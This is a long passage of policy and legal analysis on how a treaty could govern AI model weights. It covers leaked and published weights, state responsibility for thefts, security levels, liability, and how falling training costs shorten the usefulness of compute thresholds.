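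If leaked weights count as published, a thief faces less legal risk by posting them publicly than by selling them to one foreign government. The sale would be an unlicensed export, while the posting might break only the laws on hacking and trade secrets. The State Department tried to close a similar gap for weapons data in 2015. It proposed that data released without authorisation would not be in the public domain, and that knowingly passing it on would be illegal. Critics objected on free-speech grounds, and the department did not adopt the change.

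A treaty that exempted leaked weights would let a government steal a rival's model, post it anonymously, and then use it lawfully. A developer could also escape its duties by staging a leak. The treaty should therefore end a holder's duties only when the holder releases the weights as the treaty allows. After any other release, the holder would have to keep guarding its own copies, along with unreleased versions and training data. People who downloaded the leaked file would have duties only once they knew, or had received notice, that it was stolen.

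### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026 under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is about 4.5 bits for each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, so the public file is already compressed.

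By then, both Washington and Beijing had signalled that they might restrict such models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the United States was almost certain to put some Chinese AI companies on the Entity List. American officials presented the restrictions partly as retaliation for distillation. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued separately that open weights discourage investment in frontier models and would eventually leave the state to provide AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. Neither of Ball's arguments is about misuse, so they would not justify a safety treaty even if they were right.

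NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, argues that open weights let customers keep their data to themselves, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices. It also concedes that the original developer cannot control weights once they are released. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the industry that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that this does not justify exempting open models from the duty to reduce risks. That seems right, since the industry's arguments concern the benefits of open models in general and do not show that any particular model is safe to release.

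Export controls would be a clumsy way to impose such a duty. Just Security points out that developers would have to check every customer, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still help if they apply at the right chokepoints, before the developer has lost control (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

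### Are weights speech?

American courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Nobody writes a model's weights or can read ideas in them directly, but researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and a developer that posts them is sharing information with the public. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that whether weights count as speech is unsettled and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

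In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state board that licensed films had to decide quickly, that a court had to be able to review a refusal promptly, and that the government had the burden of proof. A similar system for models might give officials 60 days to test a model and require them to go to court to block it. They would also need to base a refusal on measured dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, and not on political views in the model's output.

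The US Supreme Court has held that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights, so the United States could not enforce a treaty's ban on publishing weights if its courts considered the ban a violation of free speech. Duties on companies that run models for customers would probably be easier to defend because they regulate a service and leave the weights available.

### China's policy and the countries that rely on it

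Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. On 17 July, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Many observers took this as a commitment to open weights, but Webster points out that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. The government could have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3, so it presumably considered the risk acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change that judgement, since China already monitors its internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks against Chinese interests are a more likely reason for the government to restrict open-weight models.

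The October draft is consistent with his view. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). K3 exceeds the draft's size threshold, but its weights were already public. A successor to K3 might need approval.

Other countries have a lot at stake in that decision. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they were built, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and another 4 combined this with training from scratch. Lawfare reports, for example, that Rio de Janeiro's city government built a model on Alibaba's Qwen and published it two days after the June order against Anthropic.

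*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October by the Washington think tank CNAS, considers what tighter Chinese rules would mean for such countries. It describes Beijing's draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for openness. Rio could keep using the Qwen weights it already has, but it would fall behind if Alibaba stopped publishing new ones.

Open weights also create some dependence while they remain available. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives weights away to sell the products and services around them. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe would swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. Countries that rely on open weights would have good reason to reject a treaty in which the United States and China alone decided which weights everyone else could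 have.

### Duties before and after a release

*Assessment* has to come first because it is the only one of these duties that can prevent a release. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing how widely a developer may release its model on the test results. Testers need to assume that users will remove the safety training. The treaty also has to state that publication is a controlled act, or national export laws may exempt it.

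*Notice* to other parties takes little effort and helps even if nobody blocks the release. Model A's developer could report the planned date, the test results and the file's hash 60 days before release. Other governments could then run their own tests, and software companies could use the model to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers had it.

A treaty could require hosting platforms such as Hugging Face to refuse files that match the hash of a banned or stolen model, and to remove altered versions when a treaty body identifies them. People would still share the files through peer-to-peer networks, which have no central operator. The duty would mostly deter casual users, who might otherwise find a dangerous model through a simple search.

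*Large deployers*, the companies that run models for others, matter more because big models need expensive hardware. At its published size, Kimi K3 needs at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost about $625,000 at 2025 prices. Most people will therefore use it through a hosting service, which can check and suspend customers much as the original developer could.

A criminal could also rent 20 chips, for about $40 an hour at the price assumed for Model A, and run K3 privately. The treaty would need to cover companies that rent out clusters of this size as well as those that sell access to a model. These companies could check their customers' identities without monitoring their activity, and investigate when other evidence pointed to an attack. These measures would not affect someone who owned the chips or used a smaller model.

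*Limits on further training* become more important after publication, because anyone with enough chips can build on weights that cost someone else tens of millions of dollars. Chip monitoring would still miss adapters and light fine-tuning, so tests before release have to account for them.

### Models that are already public

The simplest option is to exempt models that were public before the treaty. This would protect users like Rio's city government and avoid a ban that nobody could enforce. But developers would have a reason to publish as much as possible before the deadline. Negotiators could reduce that incentive by choosing a cut-off date in the past, such as the day talks began. A blanket exemption would also cover any public model that later turned out to be dangerous, for example because someone found a better way to fine-tune it.

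Listing would put named public models in an annex, so that hosting platforms and deployers know which ones require extra care and officials can apply the lineage clause to altered versions. It could not recall the models, and it would help people looking for the most dangerous ones find them. Governments would also argue over each entry. The United States, for example, might want to list K3 to protect American companies from a cheap competitor. The treaty should therefore require a failed test for each listing, not just an accusation of distillation.

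Parties would monitor public models by sharing reports of serious misuse and retesting the strongest models every few months, including with new tools and fine-tuning methods. Ordinary users would have no monitoring duties. Monitoring would show which defences needed work, though it would not stop an attack by itself. It would also show what anyone can already do with public models, which officials need to know when they assess a new release.

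The best arrangement would exempt people who merely possess or use old public models, monitor the most capable models, and list only those that fail an agreed test. Listing should put duties on platforms, large deployers and people who publish altered versions. Rio could keep running a listed model on its own servers, but it would need to get an improved version tested before publishing it.

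## Who is responsible when weights leak?

A model can also become public because someone steals or leaks it. Those responsible may go to prison if caught. But if criminals use the stolen model to attack hospitals in another country, that country's government will want to know whether any other state is legally responsible. International law has general rules on when one state can hold another responsible, but no state is known to have brought a claim over a leaked model.

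### Leaks so far

On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta announced its LLaMA model, a user of the forum 4chan leaked it by posting a torrent, a link that lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another without a central server. Meta sent copyright notices to get copies taken off GitHub and Hugging Face, but these did not stop the torrent. LLaMA came in versions of up to 65 billion parameters, and within about a week of the leak a programmer had published free software that could run a small version on a laptop.

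Two US senators wrote to Meta in June to ask how it had assessed the risk of misuse. No government treated the leak as a wrong by the United States, and in July Meta published LLaMA's successor for anyone to download. The leaked model was too weak to do much damage, so the case is better evidence of how fast weights spread than of how governments would react to a dangerous leak.

In later cases, the weak point was another company that held the weights. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model by the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive said that a customer's employee had leaked it. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that in the second, the criminals got in through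 a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, they reached a few customers' unfinished model weights but were mainly after access tokens to resell.

### When a leak is a state's own act

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, collected the general rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for conduct that breaches its international obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as the state's own. The state must then stop the wrongful act if it is continuing and make full reparation for the injury it caused.

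Soldiers, spies and local officials count as the state, even when they exceed their orders. So does a company when it acts on a government's instructions or under its control. Being based in a country is not enough to make a private company count as the state. If Model A's developer leaves a server unprotected and a criminal copies the weights, the developer's home state has not itself leaked them.

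A state can break international law by failing to prevent harm by private actors. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy and then failing to end the occupation, although it did not treat the initial attack as Iran's own act. If weights leaked from a private company, its home state's responsibility would similarly depend on whether the state had a duty to make the company guard them.

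### Does due diligence cover a digital file?

A state's duty to prevent weights from leaking would most likely come from due diligence, the obligation to take reasonable measures to prevent activities under its control from harming other states. This obligation developed largely through disputes about pollution and one about naval mines.

In the *Trail Smelter* case, sulphur fumes from a private smelter in Canada damaged crops and trees in the United States. Arbitrators held Canada responsible in 1941, saying that no state may let fumes from its territory injure another if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Model A fits this principle badly because a file harms nobody until someone runs it, whereas the fumes did damage as soon as they crossed the border.

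The *Corfu Channel* case is a closer precedent. Two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It held that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. The principle isn't limited to pollution, so it could cover a government that knows a gang on its territory is preparing an attack with a stolen model. It helps much less against a government that never asked how well its companies guard their weights.

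*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned a mill that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The ICJ said a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment, and must assess the cross-border effects of risky industrial projects beforehand. It found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but did not find that the mill had caused unlawful pollution, and it awarded no compensation. For Model A, the equivalent duties would be to test the model for dangerous abilities and warn other governments about a theft. However, the court was applying a river treaty and environmental law.

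The ICJ's July 2025 opinion on climate change (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025) gives the fullest account of due diligence. A state needs laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that cover private companies as well as public bodies, and it has to stay vigilant to make them work. The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm. It also depends on the state's resources, but a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay. A state's failure to regulate is its own conduct, so holding it responsible does not require attributing a company's actions to it.

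Much of this would suit model weights. A leak of a model that had failed a worst-case test could do serious and irreversible harm, which would justify a demanding standard. But the court was interpreting duties to protect the environment, and its opinion is advisory.

Governments also disagree about whether any duty of due diligence applies in cyberspace. UN members have agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but they adopted this as a voluntary norm. The British government said in 2021 that calling it a non-binding norm suggested there was not yet enough state practice to establish a legal rule. Israel has expressed similar doubts, while France, Germany and the Netherlands consider the duty binding. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts also thought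 the duty existed. But they took it to mean stopping harmful operations that a state knows about, and rejected a general duty to prevent them. Even on their view, a state might not be obliged to make a company protect its weights from thieves.

An injured state could still make a respectable argument from *Corfu Channel* and the climate opinion, but it could not count on winning. It might not get a hearing, because the ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction.

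### How well should weights be guarded?

A court that accepted the duty would still have to decide what counts as reasonable protection. In a 2024 report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. They also identified 38 ways to attack a developer and estimated which attackers could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company that helped write the report.

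| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
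| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL3 would be a low standard for Model A, because a state that could steal the file for $10 million would pay a seventh of what the developer spent on chips to train it. SL5 would be hard for a company to reach without help from its government's security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements, appeared only in May 2026, so a court would struggle to call a state negligent for not enforcing a standard that the industry was still writing.

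*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that the security levels leading developers have reached are not public and that some weights are still on researchers' own laptops. Anthropic said in May 2025 that the protections it was then introducing targeted sophisticated non-state attackers, but not nation-states or sophisticated insiders. Those protections correspond roughly to SL3. A treaty would need confidential audits, because governments have good reason not to rely on a rival's claims about its security, and developers can't reasonably be expected to publish their weaknesses.

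Guarding the weights does not protect the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five security levels for training methods and design know-how. An employee could pass on some of this knowledge in a short conversation, and a rival that learned enough this way could train its own version of Model A without stealing anything the treaty lists.

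### Model A is stolen

Suppose Model A belongs to a private company in state X. Agents of state Y copy the weights and post them anonymously. A criminal group in state Z fine-tunes the model to break into hospital computers, then shuts down hospitals in state W and causes $300 million of damage. All four governments deny blame.

**State Y** has the weakest defence, because its agents' acts count as its own. But W would have to prove who the agents were, which would be hard if they posted the file anonymously. It is also unclear which existing obligation Y broke, since international law has no general ban on spying. X could argue that breaking into servers on its territory violated its sovereignty, though governments disagree about when a remote intrusion does so. W has a weaker claim, because Y stole nothing from W and no general rule forbids publishing a dangerous file. Under a treaty that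 banned unauthorised transfer and publication, Y would clearly have broken its obligations to both X and W.

**State X** is a victim too, and the company's carelessness is not X's own act. W would have to show that X had a duty to regulate the company's security and failed to do so. If that duty exists and X had no security rules for a model it knew to be dangerous, W would have a fair case. If X required SL4 and checked that the company met it, but Y spent $500 million to get past it, X probably did all that anyone could expect.

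**State Z** is not responsible for what the criminals did unless it directed them or later adopted their conduct as its own. Its duty under *Corfu Channel* depends on what it knew. Light fine-tuning takes only hours, so Z may have learned of it after the attack. If W had sent Z a warning and the group's address a week before the attack, and Z had failed to act, W's claim against Z would be its strongest against any of the three under existing law.

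To recover its $300 million, W would have to prove that the breach caused its loss. A state can be responsible without causing any damage, but compensation requires what the ICJ calls "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. W's claim wouldn't fail just because several states and a criminal group contributed to the injury. The court made Albania pay for all the damage to the British ships, although it had not found that Albania laid the mines. W can also bring a claim against one responsible state without suing the others.

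Compensation is harder to win when a state has failed to prevent harm. In 2007, the ICJ held that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded no compensation because nobody had shown that trying would have stopped the killings. W would face the same problem in seeking compensation from X. If Y's agents got in with a $5,000 phishing campaign, decent security would have kept them out. If Y spent $500 million, X could admit that its rules were too lax and still argue that better ones would have made no difference.

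The changes made in Z weaken the link further. W would first have to prove that the criminals' model descended from Model A, and then that the theft had given them the ability to attack the hospitals. How difficult this is depends on what the group did to the model:

- If the group only removed the refusals, the hacking ability came from Model A, and the link to the theft is fairly strong.
- If it added 10^24 FLOP of training on hacking, or merged Model A with a stronger hacking model, much of the dangerous ability may have come from elsewhere.
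- If it trained a separate student on the stolen model's answers, W would have to show what those answers contributed.
- If a public model could have done the same job, X and Y could argue that the attack would have happened without the theft.

If worst-case testing had already shown that Model A could break into hospital systems after light fine-tuning, X could hardly say that the fine-tuning in Z was an unforeseeable event. The results would be evidence against the government that ordered the tests. Avoiding testing would not protect X much, though, because the ICJ expects states to look for the scientific information they need to judge a risk.

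W also has responsibilities. International tribunals can refuse compensation for losses that an injured state could reasonably have avoided. If W's hospitals had ignored a security update for months, or W had left infected machines running after it discovered the attack, W would probably receive less compensation.

### Why the file can't go back

Cessation works well for wrongs that continue. For example, a state can release a prisoner or withdraw its troops. Y can take down its own post, but that doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. X's part in the leak is over, so it can only stop any continuing failure to protect its other models.

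Restitution means putting things back as they were before the wrongful act. In 1962, the ICJ ordered Thailand to return any objects it had taken from a Cambodian temple. Returning an object leaves the taker without it, but if Y sends Model A back to X, X receives a file it already has and Y can keep a copy. When restitution is materially impossible, the law requires compensation instead.

Compensation could cover the harm to W's hospitals and the company's lost sales, but it would not stop further attacks with Model A, and the amount would be hard to settle while criminals were still finding new uses for the model. When the exact damage is uncertain, the ICJ can in exceptional cases award an overall sum. It did this in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for damage during a war that had ended almost two decades earlier.

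The most useful claim is one that a state can bring before any leak. Because a breach does not require damage, a party that kept a dangerous model at SL2 when the treaty required SL4 would already be violating the treaty. Every other party could demand that it fix the problem, even if they had suffered no harm.

### What a treaty could add

A clause on *minimum security* would spare W from having to prove that due diligence applies to files. It could require SL4 for any model that failed a worst-case test, and SL5 once inspectors agreed that SL5 was achievable. The same level should apply to every custodian, including cloud companies and testing laboratories, because a thief will choose the weakest one. This would be stricter than ordinary due diligence, which expects less of poorer states. A country that couldn't meet the standard would need help, or would have to leave the weights elsewhere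 and use the model over a network.

*Prompt notice* is a lighter burden by comparison. The Soviet Union took two days to tell the world about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, and within five months states had agreed on a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. Existing rules on weights are looser. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks detected its second break-in on 24 October, according to 杨, but told customers on 9 November.

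Sixteen days would be far too long for Model A. If the thief's server could upload 100 megabits a second, it would need 44 hours to send anyone the complete 2-terabyte file, or 11 hours to send the 4-bit version. Notice within 24 hours might therefore let officials shut down the server while it was still the only source of the full file. With a 10-gigabit connection, they would have less than half an hour.

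Early notice is useful only if other states have agreed to help with containment. X would send them the file's hash and tests for recognising altered versions, so that hosting platforms and chip-rental companies could treat the file like a banned public model. X should also share what it knows about the model's hacking abilities, which would help even after containment had failed, because W's hospitals could fix the flaws the model was best at exploiting.

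States and companies will hesitate to report a leak if doing so exposes them to a claim. The treaty should provide that reporting a leak is not an admission of fault, and should increase what a state owes if it conceals a theft.

*Strict liability* would go further and make X pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable for damage the satellite does on the ground. In 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, without having to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

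A similar rule would let W recover its losses without having to examine a foreign company's security. It would also give X a reason to require better security than the treaty's minimum. But Cosmos 954 fell by accident, and Canada knew whose it was. Model A reached W through two deliberate crimes, and strict liability would make X pay for both while Y, which is harder to identify, might pay nothing. Strict liability could also deter honest reporting of leaks. And if it applied to leaks but not to authorised releases, a developer could avoid it by publishing the model.

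The potential cost would deter governments from accepting liability for leaked weights, since people could misuse the same file for many years. Nuclear law has a partial solution. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, the operator of a nuclear plant can remain liable for an accident involving material stolen from it, but countries can cap the amount, and claims end at most 20 years after the theft.

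A cap on liability would make strict liability easier to accept but would weaken the incentive to prevent theft. Suppose better security costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a theft from 2% to 1%. It is worth buying if a theft would do more than $5 billion of damage. If X's liability stops at $1 billion, the extra security saves X only $10 million a year in expected payments, so X would not buy it even if a theft would do $20 billion of damage.

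Strict liability should therefore not replace the security clause. A better rule would presume that X was at fault whenever a covered model leaked, and let X rebut this with audits showing that the required protections were working. The burden of proof should fall on X because X has the evidence. If X succeeded, it would owe W at most a capped contribution, perhaps from a fund that all the parties paid into. If it failed, or hid the leak, the cap would not apply. Y would be liable without a cap for stealing and publishing the model, and X could recover from Y whatever it had paid W.

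## How long does a rule about weights stay useful?

Even if Model A's developer never loses a copy, others can build models with the same abilities. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so each year a developer needs less computation to build a model as good as Model A. As such models become more common, guarding Model A's weights protects less and less.

Three falling quantities matter here, and people often confuse them:

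- The training compute needed for a given ability determines who can make an equivalent of Model A.
- The cost of running a model with that ability determines how much someone can do with it.
- The size of the machine needed to run it determines whether a chip inspector would notice.

For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of progress with similar halving times of six to eight months. But one measures training compute, while another, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the prices people pay to run models. Because the estimates measure different things, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

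### Training compute for a given ability

The most quoted estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance falls threefold each year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), and Epoch AI summarises their work in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months. They counted gains from pre-training, the main training run, but not from later training.

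Most newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

ability = k × log(F) + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, which gives exp(1.77), or about sixfold. However, they could estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, which separately implied yearly falls of 4, 5 and 20 times. With statistical error, the range was 1 to 50.

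Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, reported an even higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper tracks the smallest training run that had reached each of several benchmark scores, using models from 2023 to 2025. The size of that run fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of almost 60-fold. This method suits the question of how long Model A stays rare because it measures how fast others catch up with an ability someone has already demonstrated, including through distillation.

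But the results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and a critic argued that this spread shows the method is unreliable. Later developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models move some computation from training to use. Scher settled on an expected 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic's own forecast for one benchmark score implied a 13-fold fall over the next year, so Scher and the critic disagreed more about the method than about the likely rate.

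Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea of a single rate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models of two designs, the Transformer and the older LSTM it replaced. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. The 2024 figures imply a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but at small scales Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold.

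If they are right, someone with a few dozen chips gains much less from new methods than the headline figures suggest. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated to training runs about 100,000 times larger than their own. Small developers could also look for methods that suit their scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers with fixed compute might make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A treaty that capped training would give every laboratory a reason to attempt this.

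Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The evidence is poor, but threefold now looks low as a central estimate because it leaves out all the gains developers make after pre-training.

### Running costs and machine size

The price of using a given ability has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching set scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell about 13-fold a year, more slowly for games (7- to 10-fold) and faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for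 0.04 cents a question.

These are prices, so they also reflect competition and cheaper chips. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge extra for something new. *The Price of Progress* looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. That left an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

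A criminal benefits from a lower price, whatever caused it. If a hacking campaign with Model A costs $100,000 today and prices fall 13-fold each year, an equivalent campaign would cost about $7,700 in one year and $600 in two.

Providers can't control how people use a model once it can run on a private machine. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on one consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less on several measures. If the same lag applied to dangerous skills, people could run an equivalent of Model A at home within about a year. Small models may do worse in practice than on benchmarks, though, so the real delay could be longer.

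### Model A's shelf life

A simple formula turns a yearly rate into a shelf life:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Model A took C₀ = 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the compute needed to train an equivalent model falls by a factor of g each year. The requirement therefore falls to C after ln(C₀/C) / ln(g) years. For the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, C₀/C is 50. If g = 3, the requirement reaches that limit after 3.91 / 1.10, or about 3.6, years. After that, a developer could build an equivalent of Model A in a training run that the draft does not ban, though inspectors would still have to approve it.

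A later date matters more for enforcement. The 16 H100-class chips that the draft leaves unmonitored could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Once that is enough to make an equivalent model, someone could do so without inspectors knowing. The table gives both dates, and what it would cost to rent the chips to make an equivalent after two years, at today's rental prices.

| Yearly fall in compute (g) | Until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Until 16 chips could do it in a year | Chip cost after two years |
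|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 years | 8.0 years | $17 million |
| 3 | 3.6 years | 5.0 years | $8 million |
| 6 | 2.2 years | 3.1 years | $1.9 million |
| 10 | 1.7 years | 2.4 years | $700,000 |
| 20 | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | $175,000 |
| 50 | 1.0 year | 1.4 years | $28,000 |

Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 therefore gives a shelf life of one to almost six years. The shelf life is most sensitive to g when g is low. Raising g from 2 to 3 shortens it by two years, while raising g from 20 to 50 shortens it by less than four months.

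The formula also assumes that g stays constant. If the findings of Gundlach and colleagues hold for frontier models, progress would slow as the training runs got smaller. For example, if g were 10 until the requirement fell to 5 × 10^24 FLOP and 3 after that, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take 2.5 years instead of 1.7.

AI systems that do AI research could have the opposite effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether such research could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers, and it did in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress explained more of the uncertainty in that result than all the other inputs combined. If this acceleration began, every date in the table would be too late.

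### How far open models trail closed ones

These dates apply to people with little computing power. A large company could train a rival to Model A now, using as much compute as Model A took, and publish the weights. How soon that happens depends on the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and the best closed models at four to seven months for hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in AISI's tests of open models from most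 of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to put the gap for AI in general at four to eight months.

If Model A led the field in hacking, keeping its weights secret might therefore delay the publication of a model with that level of ability by only about half a year. A treaty could lengthen this delay by also stopping other large developers from publishing equally dangerous models. Developers with less compute would be the next to catch up, and the dates in the table would then become relevant.

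The gap may also have widened since. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were unusually large advances in hacking ability. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

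A half-year delay before open models catch up with closed ones can still be useful. It gives software companies with early access to a closed model time to repair flaws. The same delay would probably help less against biological weapons, because developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment can take years.

### Old abilities spread, new ones stay scarce

One objection is that Model A's shelf life matters little, because the treaty can move on to newer models. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continued for the 3.6 years in which Model A's requirement fell to 10^24 FLOP, the largest runs would grow about 300-fold, to 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Small developers would then have an equivalent of Model A, but the leading laboratories would have far stronger models, whose weights would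 still be worth guarding.

The objection holds for dangers that depend on who has the better model. A bank might use a newer model to defend itself against a hacker who has an equivalent of Model A. But if Model A can help a novice make a pathogen, so can its equivalent, however strong the newest models are. And if a treaty caps training for everyone, the leaders can no longer stay ahead by using more compute.

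### Keeping the rule up to date

The obvious response is to lower the compute threshold, which the MIRI draft allows. With g = 10, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 after one year and 10^22 after two to keep the same abilities out of reach. But after about eight months, or 18 months with g = 3, the limit would be below what 16 unmonitored chips can do in a year. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* concludes that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

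Any reduction should happen automatically, on a schedule that the parties can vote to stop. If each reduction needed a new agreement, the United States or China could block it by doing nothing.

A capability-based list needs no such schedule, because it does not depend on how much compute was used to train a model. The list should use a fixed level of ability rather than a ranking. Under a rule like the top-ten test in China's draft export controls, Model A would drop off the list once ten better models existed, even though it would be just as dangerous. However, a list does not help inspectors find a small secret training run.

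Expiry and review clauses deal with rules that have outlived their purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. For a cap on training, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took. The end of a fixed period is clear to everyone, but companies could spend the last months before it preparing to race.

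A fixed end date would work badly for the duties on a single model, because the right date depends on g. For Model A, three years would be too short if g were 2 and too long if g were 20. Officials could instead check every six months whether outsiders can get the listed ability from public models. If so, the developer could stop paying for SL4 security, but hosting platforms and large deployers would keep their duties for dangerous public models.

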